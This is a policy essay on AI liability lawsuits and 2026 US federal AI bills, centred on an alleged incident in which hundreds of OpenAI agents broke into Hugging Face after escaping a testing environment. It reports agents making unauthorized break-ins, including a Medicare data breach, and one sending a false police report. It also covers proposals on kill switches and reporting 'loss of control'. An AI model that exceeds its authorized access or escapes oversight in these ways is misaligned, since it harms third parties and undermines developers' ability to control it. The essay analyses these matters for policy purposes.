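AI agents plainly carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face had to pay for the cleanup, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

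Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a law group, filed the first of these suits against OpenAI on September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in knowingly or through "willful blindness", partly by disabling the agents' cyber guardrails. It wants a court order barring unauthorized access to computers. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hoped an order would make the whole industry change how it develops AI.

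LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order or the return of their money, but not damages. The plaintiff itself must also have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will get no compensation and no lawyer will collect a one-third contingency fee, although the court could order OpenAI to pay LASST's legal fees.

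California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit against OpenAI on November 16. Farrell's *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident* (2026) reports that Bonta likened the company's conduct to a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled it out for problems other developers share. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700 and the penalty at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation per agent, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million, though a court order to change its testing could cost it far more.

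Four nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. One is Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents, including a false report that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It too seeks a court order instead of damages.

All three cases are at an early stage. None depends on a contingency fee, which suggests that nonprofits and states will bring most of the cases over break-ins with little measurable damage. Hugging Face has a more conventional claim for its costs, but it may have commercial reasons not to sue a leading AI developer.

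### What the trial lawyers' association wants

The American Association for Justice (AAJ) lobbies for trial lawyers. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter covers many subjects, including asbestos, pesticides and nursing homes. The technology entries include liability for AI, legal standards for advanced AI products, forced arbitration in terms of service, and children's safety online. They don't mention AI agents, logs or spending limits. Such reports list subjects rather than positions, but AAJ's chief executive, Linda Lipsen, states some of its positions in her columns.

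In *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity*, Lipsen (2026) praises three bills on children's online safety and privacy that a Senate committee passed in August. She emphasizes wording that protects most families' right to sue and preserves stronger state laws. She also reports that the AAJ opposed a Federal Trade Commission statement calling for national AI "guardrails", because it would limit states' ability to protect people and provide remedies.

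The association's position on whether software is a product also depends on which answer lets lawsuits proceed. In an Ohio case against Uber, it argued that apps are not products (Lipsen, 2025, *Industries line up in Washington seeking immunity through preemption of state laws*). If they were, Ohio's product liability law could have replaced passengers' other claims. Yet the AAJ also lobbies on a federal bill that would treat AI systems as products and create a new right to sue over them.

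Lipsen is open about the financial interest, telling members that the association works "to protect your practices". But the association sometimes defends specific safeguards. In 2026 it opposed a proposal to allow self-driving vehicles without manual brakes, and another that would have reduced the crash data companies must report. Crash data helps regulators find defects and lawyers prove them. Trial lawyers have the same reason to want AI developers to keep logs and disclose incidents. They can also gain from detailed safety rules, since a broken rule is useful evidence, as long as following the rules doesn't protect a company from being sued.

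### The AI LEAD Act

The federal bill is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, from a law firm, sets out its main provisions:

- A developer would be liable for a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about its product. It could be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care.
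- A court could infer a design defect without proof of the specific flaw if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and had no other sole cause.
- A deployer, meaning a person or business that uses the AI, would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It might also have to pay if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek repayment.
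- Contracts could not waive people's rights, restrict where or how they sue, or unreasonably limit liability.
- Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, generally within four years of when the victim discovered or should have discovered the harm and its cause.
- States could keep or pass stronger protections.

The bill would ease three of the four obstacles. Users could avoid arbitration clauses, victims would need less technical proof, and liability would be clearer. But a dental practice could end up paying for a scheduling agent's defect if the start-up that built the agent went bankrupt. A $2 million class action that costs $1.5 million to bring also still wouldn't be worthwhile unless the court ordered the developer to pay the lawyers' fees, which the bill allows.

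The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the AAJ was still lobbying on it in early 2026.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI, as a product. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless, and it can't avoid this liability by contract. It is also responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

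The directive makes it considerably easier for victims to prove their claims. If a victim has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence such as an agent's logs, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

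However, only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and loss of data they don't use for work. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. If an agent pays $300 for a $150 pump, the customer has no claim, and a company can't claim if an agent erases its customer records. The European Commission also proposed a separate law to make carelessness claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

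European lawyers have less reason than American ones to look for victims. Many countries restrict contingency fees, and the loser usually pays part of the winner's costs. Approved consumer organizations can sue on behalf of groups of people, but they need funding.

### Do lawsuits make products safer?

Lawsuits can reveal dangers that regulators have missed. In 2010 Brooke Melton died in a crash after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet slipped and cut the engine. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer found that General Motors had changed the switch's design without changing the part number. GM recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The federal car safety agency had twice considered the problem and decided not to open an investigation. A lawsuit against an AI developer could similarly force the developer to hand over test records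 it would otherwise keep private.

Companies sometimes act soon after they are sued. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. The publicity probably mattered as much as the possible damages, and an agent's wrong purchase would attract far less publicity.

The threat of damages also steers safety spending toward preventing harms that lawyers will sue over. Suppose one safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and would prevent one death a year. If the victim's family would have a 30% chance of winning $5 million, the developer saves an expected $1.5 million and buys the safeguard. Another safeguard also costs $1 million and would prevent an error that costs 50,000 people $40 each. It would save them $2 million, but it saves the developer nothing because no lawyer would take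 their case.

Law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that product liability may not be worth its cost for widely sold products. Customers and regulators already punish companies for dangerous products, they wrote, and lawsuits consume roughly a dollar in legal and other costs for every dollar that victims receive. Their argument applies better to an agent's customers, who can switch to a rival, than to a stranger whose website the agent breaks into.

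Lawsuits are also slow. Some GM engineers knew about the switch before the car went on sale, about a decade before the recall. Mobley's case will be four years old when Lin hears arguments about whether it can continue as a group claim, and employers may be using very different software by then. Speed matters most for catastrophic harms, because damages can't undo them and a company can't pay more than it owns.

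Some harms never lead to a lawsuit. The researchers who lost access to Australia's Medicare data were only inconvenienced, and people who never learn that an agent copied their records can't sue over it.

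## Where the groups stood in the fight over federal AI law

American trial lawyers and unions both rely on state law. Most of the lawyers' claims arise under it, and it provides unions with rules such as California's SB 947. Both groups therefore stood to lose when Republicans in Congress and President Donald Trump tried to pre-empt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. The fight began in 2025 and was still going on in December 2026. It is a good comparison case for how organized groups act when a public rule is at stake, although much of it concerned how companies develop AI models.

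### From a moratorium to a bipartisan bill

In mid-2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Republicans were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to challenge state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

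The order achieved little in its first six months, according to a timeline that Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF). The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states, but the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) missed their deadlines. The task force had its first success after the AI developer xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's AI act. The Justice Department joined the case, and a court blocked enforcement after the state agreed to a pause. But a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and in June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

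On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report accidents and submit to outside audits. States could still have regulated how people use AI, so a law like SB 947 would probably have survived.

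The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collected objections to the bill. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits could endanger trade secrets. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave a "hard no". Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called pre-emption a "non-starter". The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought its pre-emption made it worse than nothing.

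Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised version of its main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent auditing and incident reporting. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The bill went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

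### What the seven groups did

The seven groups differed greatly in how much they said in public about federal AI law:

| Group | Public position | What it did | Did it raise agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | None visible on pre-emption or the main bills | Asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI; a broker told senators that underwriting acts as "a form of guardrails" | Yes, in exclusions that ISO is drafting |
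| Payment networks | None visible from Visa or Mastercard; a bank trade group said new laws on agents' payments "may be unnecessary" | Wrote private rules; the trade group published a white paper | Yes |
| Large buyers | None visible on the main bills | Bank executives contacted the Federal Reserve | Yes, mostly about who pays |
| Cloud companies | NetChoice, whose members include Amazon and Google, criticized the June draft's audits | Issued a statement; Microsoft had supported identity checks on customers in 2023 | Not in the statement |
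| Standards bodies | None; NIST is a federal agency | Wrote voluntary guidelines | Yes |
| Unions | Against overriding state laws | Helped organize a letter from 40 groups; two union presidents rejected the June draft | The letter made no demand about testing them |
| Trial lawyers | Against overriding state laws | Lobbied on the AI LEAD Act and other bills | Not in their lobbying report |

The groups that know most about agents' everyday mistakes, such as banks and card networks, said almost nothing about the bills. Rep. Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of ten favorable statements, less than a week after she introduced the FRONTIER Act. The statements came from AI safety groups, researchers and think tanks, and none came from an insurer, a card network, a large corporate buyer, a union or a trial lawyers' group.

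Large insurers and banks may have cared about the bill despite their public silence, since companies often lobby in private and a sponsor chooses whom to quote. But an endorsement from one of them would have helped the bill, so Trahan had good reason to publish any she received.

The silent groups also had less at stake. A federal law on how OpenAI trains its models would not change who pays when an agent buys a $300 pump, and banks and card networks can set many of their own terms by contract. Unions and trial lawyers took part mainly because they would have lost state laws or the chance to win new ones, and they asked for little that would directly make agents safer.

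### Attorneys general and advocacy groups

Much of the visible opposition to pre-emption came from state attorneys general. In November 2025, 36 of them, from 32 states, three territories and Washington, DC, asked Congress to reject a moratorium. NAAG, their national association, lists signers from Democratic states such as California and Republican ones such as Idaho and Tennessee. The signers cited scams and harmful conversations with children, and defended state laws on matters such as deepfakes, spam calls and software that sets rents. Attorneys general enforce these laws, and voters elect most of them, so they would have lost power and a popular cause under pre-emption.

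State attorneys general can also act for people who would never organize, because they already have investigators and a budget. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is an example.

By September 2026 the attorneys general had moved closer to the subject of agents, warning Congress that AI threatens the financial system (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Pape writes that they wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance. Few other organized groups have asked Congress for rules in an area where agents handle ordinary people's money.

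Advocates for children have won exceptions in bills that would otherwise limit the states. The FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors in place. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released in March would bar minors from using AI companions. On November 4, 45 attorneys general pressed Congress again to protect children online. The cause has the legitimacy that Trumbull thought diffuse interests need, because children are identifiable victims and few politicians want to oppose their parents. But these rules mostly concern chatbots and social media, and would do little about an agent that deletes a company's customer records.

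The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

AI safety organizations are small, but they were the most direct about agents escaping control. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now mentioned the Hugging Face break-in when he praised the FRONTIER Act. Comments from such groups probably helped narrow the bill's pre-emption. But their alliance with unions had limits. In May, Encode AI signed the workers' letter asking Congress to let states go further than federal law. In July, its general counsel called the FRONTIER Act "a step in the right direction", although the bill would stop states from going further in three areas.

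### Why AI developers took opposite sides

AI developers and their investors put far more money into the 2026 elections than any of the seven groups is known to have spent on AI. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Most of its money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Joe Lonsdale, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). NOTUS also lists Perplexity, which makes the Comet shopping agent, as a donor.

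NOTUS reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives a much lower number, probably because NOTUS also counts affiliated nonprofits.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to three super PACs. According to WYSU (2026), the nonprofit "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards".

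Differences in compliance costs help explain the split. Suppose a safety law requires work that costs a large developer $30 million a year. A developer that already does most of this work might pay only $5 million more, while a rival that does little of it might pay $25 million more. The careful developer can gain from the law if the added cost slows its rival down, much as careful brokers could gain from the market access rule. Conviction probably matters too, since Anthropic is paying to elect candidates who want to regulate it more strictly.

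Investors see the costs differently. A venture capital firm owns shares in many young companies, which have few lawyers to keep track of 50 states' rules. Even if a law exempts small companies, their investors hope they will grow too large for the exemption.

The developers' positions on the content of regulation were closer than their spending suggests. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. OpenAI said it was pleased that the law created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", according to a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025). OpenAI's reason resembles the boiler makers' wish for a single code.

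The spending had modest results. By late June, groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups favoring light regulation $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). They had opposed each other directly in only one race, a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, lost. Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 28 primaries, with two still to come, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won.

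These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because both groups may have picked likely winners. One of Leading the Future's candidates in Texas, for example, already had Trump's endorsement. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. After the November elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes.

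### The risk of capture

Money from AI companies raises the risk of regulatory capture on both sides. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a law that Anthropic supports would be a product of capture only if it harmed the public interest.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mostly that industry would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering discussion toward some dangers and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct lobbying. The sample is small and includes nobody from industry, so it is better evidence of what these experts feared than of how often regulatory capture happens.

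One of their categories is the capture of private regulators, such as auditors, which could happen under the FRONTIER Act. Each of the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization to assess its safety measures. A verifier that is too strict might lose its client, as steamboat inspectors could lose their $5 fee under the 1838 law. The bill tries to prevent this by having a federal official license the verifiers and having Congress's auditors report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. If developers still choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers will still be tempted to be lenient, though less so.

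### What the bills would require of agents

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The main proposals would affect agents in different ways:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Backers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) |
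| Lieu–Moran bill | A "kill switch" that a person can activate | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits and incident reports from large developers | Three House members from each party; AI safety groups |
| Warner's package | A register of agent providers and a ban on benefiting at users' expense; measures on fraud and cybersecurity | Senator Mark Warner (Democrat) |
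| Blackburn's draft | Compulsory federal evaluations; liability for developers and deployers | Senator Marsha Blackburn (Republican) |
| Democrats' plans for 2027 | Independent tests of leading models; clearer liability | Trahan and other Democrats |

Warner announced the package in July. PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026) reports that it included six new bills and that Warner also planned to make financial regulators address AI-generated content that could disrupt markets. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reports that in September four senators, two from each party, proposed a separate bill to have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

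The Medicare breach shows that these bills would leave large gaps. Testing under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill might have revealed that OpenAI's agent would break into websites, but only if the program tested internal models. A kill switch would not have helped, because nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach in time to use it.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal models, but it focuses on much larger harms than the Medicare breach caused. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It can arise from a cyberattack that a model carries out "without meaningful human oversight". Developers would also have to report a "loss of control", which might include an agent breaking into a government portal.

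The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million per violation per day. OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia after its security team had a record of the breach. A developer that was 29 days late with a report to the federal government could face a penalty of up to $29 million. But the report would go to an official in the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who had asked for such reports, and the summary mentions no duty to tell the victim.

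The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves out smaller harms. It applies only to companies that train very large models, so a start-up that builds a scheduling agent on another company's model would have no duties under it. Blackburn's draft would reach further by letting people sue over financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), but few people would sue over a $300 pump. Warner's ban on benefiting at users' expense addresses everyday shopping most directly and would also protect people who never sue.

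### Organized pressure or public alarm?

Public alarm or pressure from organized groups could explain why Congress became more interested in regulating AI in 2026. The timing suggests that each explains a different part of what happened.

Organized pressure better explains why state laws survived. The Senate rejected the moratorium in 2025, and the 36 attorneys general wrote their letter that November, months before the agent break-ins became public. Unions, attorneys general and advocacy groups could block a bill by persuading enough members of either party. Public opinion probably helped them. Gizmodo cites an advocacy group's polls, which found that 56% and 63% of respondents in the two sponsors' districts opposed weakening state AI laws, though the group had an interest in that result.

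Public alarm better explains why federal safety bills gained support. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began to take the security risks more seriously. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two days after the disclosure, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said an AI system had broken out of "its own developer's testing environment" (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the sponsors had already been revising the bill for seven weeks by then, so the break-in can explain Houchin's urgency better than it can explain what the bill contains.

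Stronger evidence came in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival. Within a week, Hawley and Blumenthal were demanding a vote on a bill they had introduced in 2025, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Their letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms". No insurer or union had started a campaign for the bill, so the incidents and warnings most likely prompted the renewed effort.

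This fits Wilson's account of policy entrepreneurs, who use a scandal to help people who have not organized. A Reuters poll published in October found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. The AI industry may have accidentally added to this concern. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the industry's election spending made AI a more visible issue for voters.

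The alarm did not lead to a federal law, however. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and took no action before the elections, and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Alarm also makes people focus on dramatic dangers, such as swarms of hacking agents, rather than small losses that nobody reports.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes their plans. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and wants the law to make clear that companies can be liable when AI acts harmfully. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate,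 instead gave priority to the effect of data centers on electricity bills.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump is still likely to veto strict rules, which would take two-thirds of both chambers to override. Londono (2026), in the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, sees this as a reason for Congress to pass light regulation. Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Some of the industry now wants a law too. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

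State laws will probably continue to differ for some time. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave these differences in place, though the elections could lead to a federal standard. Any such standard will revive the argument over pre-emption, because many developers want a single national rule in return for accepting stricter duties.

Congressional committees can investigate without the president's approval. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report actions their AI took that its designers did not intend. From January, Democrats will be able to compel executives to testify, and the answers may reveal break-ins that the victims never noticed.
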